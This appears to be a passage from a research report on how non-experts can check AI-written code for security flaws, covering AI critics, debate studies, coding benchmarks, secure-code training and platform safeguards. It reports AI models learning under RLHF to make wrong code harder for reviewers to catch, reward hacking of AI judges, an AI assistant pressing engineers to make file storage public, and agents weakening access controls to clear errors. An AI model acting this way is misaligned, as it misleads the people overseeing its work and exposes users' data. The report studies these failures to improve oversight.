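Critiques also exposed problems that an earlier rater had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this gap is probably due to CriticGPT selecting the more suspicious answers, but that selection is also useful.

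More recent work supports the idea that AI critics find flaws that non-experts can't see. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined scripts for routine tasks, of the kind a non-expert might request and use. Every script contained vulnerabilities that such a person would not notice, and reviews by the coding agent Claude Code consistently identified the common ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what share of the vulnerabilities the reviews caught, because a critic that consistently finds some kinds of flaws can also consistently miss others.

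*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human ones. Developers may have rejected good suggestions as well as bad, so the share they rejected isn't a false alarm rate. But a non-expert who accepted every AI suggestion would probably make many changes that an experienced developer would refuse.

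### Debates before judges who know less

Debate gives the judge a second opinion on the critic's claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each question had two possible answers, and two AI debaters with access to the full story each argued for one. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after questioning a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

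When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The same loss of accuracy could occur when assistants explain their own work. An app builder that tells the practice owner why its code is safe acts as a single adviser, with nobody arguing the other side.

The judges in this experiment lacked information more than skill. Software also checked whether the debaters' quotations came from the story, so judges could rely on that part of the evidence without having read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, but used only AI models as judges. Debate was better than a single adviser on every task. But when the judge had the same information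 as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

This suggests that debate would help the practice owner more with evidence they haven't seen, such as a database setting, than with a rule they can see on the screen but can't interpret.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more hopeful results from a newer experiment with people. Non-experts chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The starting figure was low because the researchers had deliberately given about half the participants a mistaken belief about the topic. Still, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing,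 and it is too low to rely on when deciding whether to publish patient records.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. They report that it did, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be due to chance. There is therefore little reason to expect that a user who has followed a debate about one security flaw will recognise the next.

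*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. All the participants were AI models. Debate improved the verdicts for both pairs of models that worked on puzzles, but for only one of the three pairs that worked on code. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges checked less when there was a critic and tended to summarise its opinion instead. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

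A single independent critique gave almost all the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. An app builder could therefore give its customers a useful second opinion without a full debate. But the customers would have to check that opinion, and non-experts may be even less able to check it than the AI judges that failed to do so.

### When training makes errors more persuasive

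Checking gets harder if AI models learn to produce mistakes that reviewers miss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains many models to give answers that people rate highly, but it doesn't discourage flaws that raters can't see. A model may even learn to make its answers look better without making them more correct, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, one that wrote programs and one that answered questions about long texts. They used automatic stand-ins for human ratings. For programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two simplest of a set of tests, because hired evaluators in a pilot study had often relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators then judged the models' output from before and after training, with ten minutes for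 each program and three for each answer.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, rating model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general rating model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

For programs, the evaluators' catch rate fell from about 70% to 52%. They approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, though the share of correct programs had barely changed. The evaluators were experienced Python programmers, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs. But those programs were more tangled, contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

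The results for questions are now much weaker evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The rating model wasn't given the texts at all, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When they supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the version with the general rating model and didn't rerun the tests with people.

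The result for programs has held up better. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, another version of their critique, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that many companies have to cut texts short too, and that they withheld the texts from the rating model to imitate people with no time to read them. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and one small model, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It is reasonable evidence that training can make a model's code harder to review, but not that this has happened with current coding tools.

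Both sides agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. That matters for app builders, because a customer who tries out a site and likes it has judged it by a few simple tests. A company that trained its model on such approval would reward apps that work on screen, even if strangers could read their customer data.

Critics could develop the same fault, since a critic trained on people's ratings may learn to write convincing comments instead of correct ones. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors plant bugs in code and then rate critiques of it, so the contractors knew what a good critique should mention. Training models to debate an opponent may also help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way exploit an AI judge's weaknesses less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

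### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation helps a reviewer if it is easier to check than the work itself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses this idea to account for earlier experiments, most of which found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI advice. Some explanations take more effort to check than others, and they can reduce this overreliance when they make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. A page of technical reasons may be as hard to check as the code, so a busy user will probably accept both.

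Suppose the physiotherapy practice's site lets patients open exercise sheets from a folder called "/sheets" and stores letters about patients in another called "/sheets-private". The code is meant to limit patients to the exercise sheets by refusing any file whose location doesn't begin with "/sheets". But "/sheets-private" begins with those characters too, so any patient who knows or guesses a letter's location can open it.

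CriticGPT found this kind of flaw in ChatGPT's answer to one of the tasks Perry and colleagues set their participants. Its comment was, in essence, that checking how a location begins is insecure, because an attacker could use a similarly named folder or a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. It recommended a Python function called "commonpath" or another more robust check. The comment is correct and a programmer could act on it, but to the practice owner it would sound as plausible as an invented bug.

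The critic could instead create some harmless test files and give the owner three links to open while signed in as a test patient.

| Link | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An exercise sheet in "/sheets" | It opens | It opens |
| A test letter in "/sheets-private" | The site refuses | It opens |
| A test invoice in "/accounts" | The site refuses | The site refuses |

The owner doesn't need to know how to program to see that a patient can open a letter they shouldn't. The exercise sheet shows that the links work, and the invoice shows why the owner might have believed the folders were protected. If the critic had invented the flaw, the letter would not have opened, and the owner would have had a reason to doubt the report. Prompts that show the consequences of an agent's action help users in a similar way.

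A demonstration can still mislead someone who takes it for a complete test. The function CriticGPT recommended compares whole folder names, so it would protect the letters from this attack, but it doesn't by itself check where a symbolic link leads. If an attacker could place such a link in "/sheets", the site might still expose the letters, even though all three test links now gave the right result.

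Critics can produce demonstrations routinely if they have to support each objection with a test a computer can run. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one AI model wrote tests for a program, and software planted small defects to see which ones the tests missed. A critic then wrote new tests for the missed defects, and software checked whether they worked, so nobody had to take the critic's word for it. Across five Python programs, this process caught 105 planted defects that a single round of test-writing had missed. The defects weren't security flaws.

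### Explanations that raise false confidence

Many agents explain their work by listing the steps they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display meant to improve on this for an agent that researches questions on the web. It listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, stated the agent's assumptions and linked to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used both this display and an ordinary log to judge whether the agent's answers were right.

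Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the log. But their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 77% with the display and 73% with the log. When they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the log (3.6). All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, and none of the tasks concerned security.

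A plausible cause of the rise in false confidence is that the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. In an earlier round of the study, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An app builder that shows its customers a tick beside "Customer data protected" could mislead them in the same way, unless the tick depends on a test such as requesting the customer table as an unauthorized user.

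### If the critic misses the flaw

A user who relies entirely on a critic can't catch what the critic misses. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and a critic flags 70 of the flawed ones and 180 sound ones. The table compares three ways of using the critic's reports. All figures are invented.

| What the user does | Flaws passed | Sound outputs rejected | Share of approved outputs still flawed |
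|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything the critic flags | 30 | 180 | 4.0% |
| Judges assertions, believing 63 correct reports and 90 false ones | 37 | 90 | 4.4% |
| Runs demonstrations, believing 68 correct reports and 10 false ones | 32 | 10 | 3.5% |

The critic reduces the share of flawed outputs from 10% to about 4% in every case. A user who judges assertions saves half of the sound outputs that the critic would have blocked, but also dismisses seven real flaws. With demonstrations, the user saves nearly all of those sound outputs and dismisses two real flaws. The 30 flaws that the critic missed get through however good the demonstrations are.

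Users can reduce that number only if they know something the critic doesn't. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows where this is likely. In every trial, the AI model Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake about leap years. Detection was much less reliable when code was wrong only because it broke a rule of a particular trade. One program, for example, called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. When several AI models reviewed code with five bugs of this kind without being told the rules, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. An aircraft mechanic who can't program might notice the mistake immediately if someone described in plain words what the program does.

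Access to data often depends on unwritten rules too, such as whether a receptionist may read treatment notes or parents may see a teenager's appointments. The practice owner would help most by stating these rules before the review, because the critic could then check the code against them and turn each one into a demonstration.

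## How far can the model itself remove the flaws?

An AI critic can only report flaws that are already in the code. If the model made fewer flaws, every later check would have fewer to catch, whatever the reviewer's skill. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the rushed programmer's review lowered the share of flawed outputs from 10% to 8%. A model that produced half as many flawed outputs would lower it to 5% before any review.

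### How often coding agents fall into known traps

Researchers usually measure the security of AI-written code with programming tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot this way, when it completed short pieces of code. Deng and colleagues report that about 40% of its completions contained vulnerabilities.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested how securely coding agents write whole features, using 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task was a feature that a human programmer had once written insecurely and that somebody later repaired. The agents received a description of the feature, and hidden tests checked whether their code worked and whether it was secure. The agent that solved the most tasks, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for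 57.0% of them but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. This share was above 70% for nine of the twelve combinations of model and agent software tested.

One of the insecure solutions was a password check for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version answered immediately for these accounts, so an attacker could time the answers to learn that a username exists, then target its owner with phishing. Someone testing the login by hand would have seen nothing wrong.

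Newer models write working code more often, but most of it still fails security tests. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks in seven programming languages from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks of different sizes, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project. Six recent agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best on security, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. These figures imply that at least 65% of each agent's working solutions were insecure. No agent avoided more than 12% of the vulnerabilities across all three task sizes, so an agent that avoids a vulnerability when writing one function may well introduce it when writing a larger part of the project.

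It is hard to tell from these benchmarks how much models have improved, because each uses different tasks. Copilot's tasks took about 20 lines of code each, while the largest tasks in the newest benchmark take more than 4,000 on average. Copilot's 40% therefore isn't directly comparable with the later results, even though it looks better. Zhao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on identical tasks with the same agent software. Gemini 3 Pro produced working code twice as often, but on the tasks that all the tested models could solve, an average of 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of the older model's.

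### What the rates say about ordinary software

The researchers chose tasks where someone had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files and lines in large projects. Most everyday programming tasks, such as changing the colour of a button, carry no such security risk, so none of these percentages applies to AI-written code in general.

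But a low rate of flaws per task can leave most apps with at least one flaw. Suppose that one programming task in twenty contains a trap and that an agent produces flawed code on three-quarters of those tasks. Fewer than 4% of its outputs would then be flawed. An app built from 100 such outputs would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one flaw, if the mistakes are independent.

The audit of live apps by Deng and colleagues fits this pattern. They began with 74,800 GitHub projects that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable and kept the 9,041 in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web apps in public use, and the researchers picked 200 at random. Apps with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4. The researchers rated about two thirds of the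 vulnerabilities as high or critical. Besides broken access control, the most common types were injection (54% of the apps) and faulty login or session checks (51.5%).

The audit found that 91% of the apps were vulnerable, but it included no comparable apps written by people, so it doesn't show that AI made the apps worse. Code written by people also has many flaws. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports research by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that the number of defects per line of code has stayed roughly constant while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months. If that continues, the number of defects will double just as fast, and AI could speed this up by making code easier to write.

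Evidence on the small scripts that office workers might request is weaker than it looks. The July 2026 study *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini the same three requests, for scripts that collect product prices from a website, send personalised emails and sort files into folders. The researchers told an AI reviewer to list at most five vulnerabilities per script, and it listed five for each of the nine scripts, so the total of 45 is a poor measure of how many there were. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand. The requests were also more technical than most non-experts could write, since they named software libraries and a Python version.

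More usefully, the study found that the three products made similar mistakes. Of the 17 distinct kinds of vulnerability, nine appeared in code from all three. For example, every email script inserted data from the recipient list into the message without checking it, so someone who could edit the list could tamper with the emails. Some of this similarity may come from using one reviewer for all the scripts. But if the similarity is real, switching to another assistant would give users little protection.

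Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to measure AI's overall effect on security. They examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and used software to estimate whether a person or an AI had written each one. For each programming language, they subtracted AI's share of the repairs from its share of the vulnerabilities introduced. The difference was positive for every language, from 0.4 percentage points for Rust to 7.6 for C#, which means that AI had a larger share in creating vulnerabilities than in repairing them.

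Even that conclusion is doubtful, because in the same paper's analysis of trends over time, AI's share of repairs was usually the higher of the two. The software that identified AI-written code was also right only 71.8% of the time in a test on equal numbers of human and AI files. Its published error rates imply that it attributed about 29% of the human-written files to AI. In the field data, it attributed 25% of Java files to AI, about the share expected if people had written all of them. The study therefore can't show whether AI has made software more or less secure overall.

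### Why models write code they could recognise as insecure

Models learn to program from public code, which includes many old mistakes, and a common mistake can look like normal practice. But models do much better when someone asks them to look for flaws, so ignorance is only part of the explanation. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 250 existing projects with planted vulnerabilities. The agents received a description of the threats each system faced, but not the type, number or location of the vulnerabilities. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, blocked the attacks without breaking the software in 67% of its attempts.

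Two Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3, were tested on both this benchmark and the one by Wu and colleagues. They repaired 45% and 42% of the projects, but neither wrote working and secure code for more than 24.7% of the tasks that didn't mention security. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that models often don't apply their security capabilities unless the task calls for it. Human code reviewers showed the same weakness when nobody told them to focus on security.

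Training can add to the problem. Companies improve coding models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass automatic tests. If the tests check only whether the software works, they miss hidden flaws, just as users' approval does. An attempt that adds access rules can even go unrewarded if a mistake in the rules stops a legitimate customer from signing in.

Users' requests usually have the same gap, which accounted for more than half of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in the audit of live apps. Another 174 came from designs meant to look good in a demonstration. One app "encrypted" the keys to users' accounts with base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and stored them in the browser. Agents also lose track of security requirements as a project grows, which accounted for another 160 vulnerabilities. Some of these were temporary shortcuts that nobody removed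 before the app went live.

### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to mention security in the request. Deng and colleagues had agents redo the tasks behind known vulnerabilities, changing one thing at a time. The baseline was a short, non-technical request to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Each percentage in the table is based on 210 runs.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
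|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asked for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Gave the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Wrote a detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| Used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate of the vulnerability, although the request didn't name it. A general request to review the changes barely helped, so an agent's report that it has checked its own work gives users little assurance. The strongest model did no better than the mid-range one.

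The detailed technical request had the worst result. According to the researchers, the agents followed its instructions more literally and used less judgement. A practice owner who tries to sound professional by copying technical instructions from a website could therefore end up with a less secure app than one who describes the app in plain words.

The experiment counted only the return of the original vulnerability or a similar one, so some of the other runs may have introduced different flaws. In addition, only four tasks involved a user asking for something insecure, such as an easily broken cipher to hide a secret key. On these, the vulnerability came back in one of 12 baseline runs and three of 12 runs with the production-ready request. The sample is too small to show that the request did harm, but there is no sign that it leads agents to refuse a bad instruction.

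Even precise security advice helped little on the harder tasks used by Zhao and colleagues. Their standard instructions already reminded the agent to consider security. When they also told it which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were both working and secure, but only 50.0% worked. The agent listed an average of seven possible weaknesses per task but often missed the relevant one. These results come from Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer models may use such advice better.

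Users shouldn't have to know which words improve security. An app builder can add those words to every request automatically, along with security instructions written by specialists. This costs the company very little, and users who can't program benefit as much as those who can.

### Training models on security tests

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants AI companies to go further and change the models themselves. In a speech on 24 March 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI coding tools "must be designed and trained from the outset" not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. He also called AI coding a huge opportunity, because software written by hand is "consistently vulnerable". An accompanying NCSC article calls for tools that write secure code by default, but also for AI reviews of all code, strict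 limits on what a program can do, and hosting that contains the damage from bad code, so the agency evidently doesn't expect training to be enough. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports that the agency also acknowledges that nobody yet knows exactly what would make AI-written software safer.

In *SecureVibe* (September 2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues tested one way to do such training. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks where both had written working code. The smaller model's code was less secure, and it was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security risk. They therefore trained it on 1,648 examples that covered security planning and testing as well as coding. Some examples required the model to work out the security requirements behind an ordinary request, while others required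 it to write tests that could distinguish vulnerable code from secure code.

After this first stage, they tried two kinds of further training. In the first, the model made eight attempts at a task, and automatic tests gave each attempt a score:

- 1 if the code worked and was secure
- 0.5 if it worked but was insecure
- −0.5 if it ran but failed both kinds of test
- −0.75 or −1 if the model produced no usable code

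Training then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the group's average and less likely to repeat those below it. Suppose all eight attempts work but only one is secure. The average is about 0.56, with the secure attempt well above it and the seven insecure ones slightly below, so the model learns to write secure code more often. But if four attempts work but are insecure and the other four fail both kinds of test, the average is zero and the insecure attempts are the best in the group, so the model learns to write more code like them. This training can therefore teach security only on tasks where the model already writes working, secure code some of the time.

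The second method avoids this problem by giving the model hints. One copy of the model tries to fulfill the ordinary request. Another copy is also given a description of the vulnerability and how someone might exploit it. At each step, training moves the first copy's choices closer to the second's, so it learns to act as if it had received the hint.

The table shows results on tasks the researchers kept out of training. In 100 of them, the model had to add features to existing projects, and in the other 420, it had to build the server side of a web app.

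| Version of the model | Existing projects: works | Existing projects: works and is secure | Web apps: works | Web apps: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| After the examples | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| After examples and scores | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| After examples and hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

The model became much better at writing secure web apps but hardly improved when working on existing projects, where the largest gain was two tasks in 100. After training with hints, it scored one or two points lower on functionality than after training on the examples alone, but it still solved more tasks than before any training. Its score on a general programming benchmark also rose slightly.

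A user who publishes whatever works would benefit less from the training than the table suggests. Before training, 15.2% of the web apps worked but were insecure. After training with examples and scores, this rose to 17.1%, because the model produced many more working apps, both secure and insecure. Among the working apps, the insecure share fell from 45% to 33%. For existing projects, about three quarters of the working solutions were still insecure.

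Tests can only reward the model for avoiding vulnerabilities that somebody has written a test for, so it might just learn to pass those tests. Wang and colleagues also tried the model on 78 tasks from Zhao's benchmark involving types of weakness absent from the training. With hints, the share of solutions that were working and secure rose from 7.7% to 19.2%, an encouraging and statistically significant gain. Companies with larger models and more computing power may get better results with the same approach, but this experiment doesn't justify telling users that the code no longer needs checking.

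### What the model needs to be told

Training can't teach a model the physiotherapy practice's unwritten rules about who may see what. Two practices could make the same request and need different access rules. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents almost never avoided vulnerabilities that depended on a policy missing from the request. Wu and colleagues had switched off the agents' tools for asking questions, so the agents had to guess the policy.

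Agents also struggle with access-related flaws even when they have more information. The repair tasks by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues described the threats to each system. The best agents fixed about 80% of the planted flaws in cryptography and secrets handling, but the best result was 60% for flaws in logins and sessions and 58% for flaws in how a system treats requests it shouldn't trust.

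A model that asked about everything would soon exhaust its user, and many security decisions don't require a question. No owner wants the site to store passwords as readable text or let strangers download the customer table. An agent should also handle routine steps that beginners don't know about. In one of the live apps, the agent set up database backups but relied on the user to keep them out of the project's public files. The user published the backups, which contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

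The agent should ask who may see or change something when neither the request nor the existing software settles it and the answer would change the access rules. For the practice, it could ask whether receptionists may read treatment notes. It shouldn't ask whether to "enable row-level security", because the owner can't judge that and the answer should always be yes. The agents that stopped proposing forbidden actions once a request stated its limits show that a few plain sentences from the user can achieve a lot. None of these coding benchmarks measures whether agents ask the right questions, which would be useful to test.

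If the user doesn't answer, the agent should choose the more restrictive option and say so. A receptionist who can't open the notes will complain within a day, but nobody will complain about notes that too many people can read. The owner will probably then ask the agent to make the notes work again, and the agent has to do so by adding a rule for receptionists instead of removing the protection.

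## Which checks can tools and platforms take over?

An agent told to make the treatment notes work again might still open them to everyone. The companies that run the app builder and the database can prevent some such mistakes, whatever code the model writes. The table shows how four kinds of protection would handle the practice's open customer table, starting with the one that requires the least judgment from the owner.

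| Protection | What happens to the open table | What the owner still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Secure default | The table is closed from the start | Who else should have access |
| Sandbox | The agent builds the site with invented customers | Which real data the agent needs |
| Release gate | A test reads the table as a stranger would, and the site stays offline | Whether a table is meant to be public |
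| Scanner or AI reviewer | The owner may get a warning | Whether the warning is right and what to do about it |

### Defaults that remove the decision

On 30 October 2026, Supabase stopped making new tables reachable through its data interface by default, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. Before the change, if an agent didn't set access rules, the site worked but the table was open. Now a page that needs the table, such as an appointments page, fails until somebody fixes it. The fix may still expose the data, because AI tools sometimes clear an error by weakening a control. The app builder can reduce this risk by offering a ready-made rule that lets signed-in customers read and change only their own rows.

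Older tables keep their existing access. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, cites a September 2026 count in which the security firm UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of them held personal data. It asked each site for a table called "users", so it may have missed open tables with names like "patients". Closing all these tables at once would break apps that are meant to be public, so the platform would have to test the tables and contact their owners.

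Ready-made components remove other decisions. A hosted login service checks and stores passwords itself, so the agent can't leave out the password check, as it did in one of the audited apps. It can also offer passkeys, which don't work on a fake site. A secret store keeps the keys to other services on the server, so they never reach a visitor's browser. A flaw in a shared component can expose every app that uses it, but the specialists who maintain it can often fix it for everyone at once.

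Without such defaults, safety can depend on somebody asking the right question. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a video tool that a non-technical employee of the consultancy Thoughtworks built with AI. While engineers were preparing it for wider use, the AI recommended making the file storage public. When they objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. The practice owner would probably have accepted the first answer. Koul and colleagues recommend templates in which storage is private and the login is already set up.

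### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can use only the files, network addresses and accounts made available to it. The app builder could give the agent a database of invented patients and withhold the password for the real one. If the owner then approved a command to delete every table, the practice would lose some work but no patient records. Anthropic's approval classifier has to detect that such a command is dangerous, whereas a sandbox works even if the danger goes undetected.

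Narrow permissions apply the same principle to the accounts an agent uses. Agents often reach databases through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. *MAP* (2026) compared the rights these servers request with what their code does. One server's instructions recommended an account with unlimited rights, although the server only read three tables. In a demonstration, a server meant only for reading data used an administrator's account. It passed on an administrative command that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, which a read-only account would have prevented.

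Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, however. In the attack through a support ticket, the agent only has to read private data and put it where the attacker can see it. A sandbox therefore also has to limit which records the agent can read and where it can send them. The platform can set strict limits by default, but the owner may have to specify that the agent needs access to the calendar but not the invoices.

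A sandbox around the agent doesn't solve the practice's original problem either, because the open table causes harm after the site is live.

### Gates that block a release

A release gate is a set of automatic tests that an app must pass before the platform publishes it. For the customer table, the gate could work as follows:

1. It creates two test customers and gives one of them an appointment containing a unique made-up phrase.
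2. It signs in as that customer and checks that the phrase appears. Otherwise, an empty answer in the next step could simply mean that the test was broken.
3. It requests the whole table without logging in, and again as the other customer.
4. It tries to change the appointment in both of these ways.
5. It blocks the release if the phrase comes back or the appointment changes.

The owner doesn't need to understand any of this. They only have to say which tables, such as the one listing opening hours, are meant to be public.

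Tests like these work better when they check what an attacker could achieve rather than how the code looks. *AuraForge* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw in NocoBase, a platform for building apps without code. Four AI-written repairs closed the flaw in different ways. Human-written tests rejected all four because they required the exact database command from the original repair. Another set of tests placed a secret in a different table and ran an attack to extract it. All four repairs passed because the attack failed.

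Some leaks happen without any error in the application code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a source map, a file that helps programmers trace errors. It contained about 512,000 lines of the product's original source code. The rule that should have kept the file out of the package was missing or incomplete, and a bug in another tool contributed. The following month, *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) presented a check for such mistakes. It inspects a package just before publication, looking for source maps, passwords, private keys, missing exclusion rules and risky outside software.

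Xie tested VibeGuard on eight invented projects, and it correctly blocked the seven flawed ones and passed the sound one. This is encouraging, but Xie designed both the gate and the projects, and one sound project is too few to show how often the gate raises false alarms. A gate that wrongly blocked half of all sound projects would have had an even chance of passing that one. VibeGuard also wouldn't find the practice's open table, because it inspects files and never sends a request to the database.

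Xie writes that in vibe coding, "security enforcement that depends on human review is not enforcement at all". Koul and colleagues take the same view of instructions to the model, which the model can misunderstand, or drop when the user pushes back. An automated check that blocks code doesn't have these weaknesses, but it stops only the flaws that somebody has written a test for.

### What scanners catch

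Static scanners look for a wider range of flaws. They examine code without running it and compare it with known unsafe patterns, such as those that allow SQL injection. They are cheap and fast, and many companies already use them.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared the warnings of two popular scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, with separate security assessments of AI-written Python programs. The table covers working programs written by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The false alarm rates are calculated from the study's other figures.

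| Benchmark | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench: web servers, tested with real attacks | 32% | 36% |
| SecEvalPlus: short tasks with security tests | 4% | 2% |
| RiskyPy: tasks chosen because scanners flag the solutions | 94% | 86% |

On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones, so a clean scan was no evidence of security. They did somewhat better on programs by another model, Qwen2.5-72B, where they flagged 42% of insecure programs and 31% of secure ones. Lunghi and colleagues chose these benchmarks to show scanners under very different conditions, so the figures aren't averages for ordinary code. On RiskyPy, an AI model judged which programs were secure, and two human experts who labelled a sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

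One rule helps explain the poor result on BaxBench. It flags servers that accept connections from any network address, which is often unwise but was required in these tasks. A scanner that only matches patterns can't take the program's purpose into account.

It also can't detect missing code, such as an absent permission check, because there is no pattern to match. Supabase's own check would find the practice's open table because it inspects the database settings instead of the code.

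An AI model can sort a scanner's warnings before anyone reads them. In a test reported by *QASecClaw* (2026), this cut Semgrep's false alarms from 560 to 64 and lowered its catch rate by only 3.1%. But the model can't recover flaws that the scanner never reported.

### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can follow data through several files and reason about what an attacker might do. Two tests from autumn 2026 measured how well such reviewers find real flaws that earlier checks had missed.

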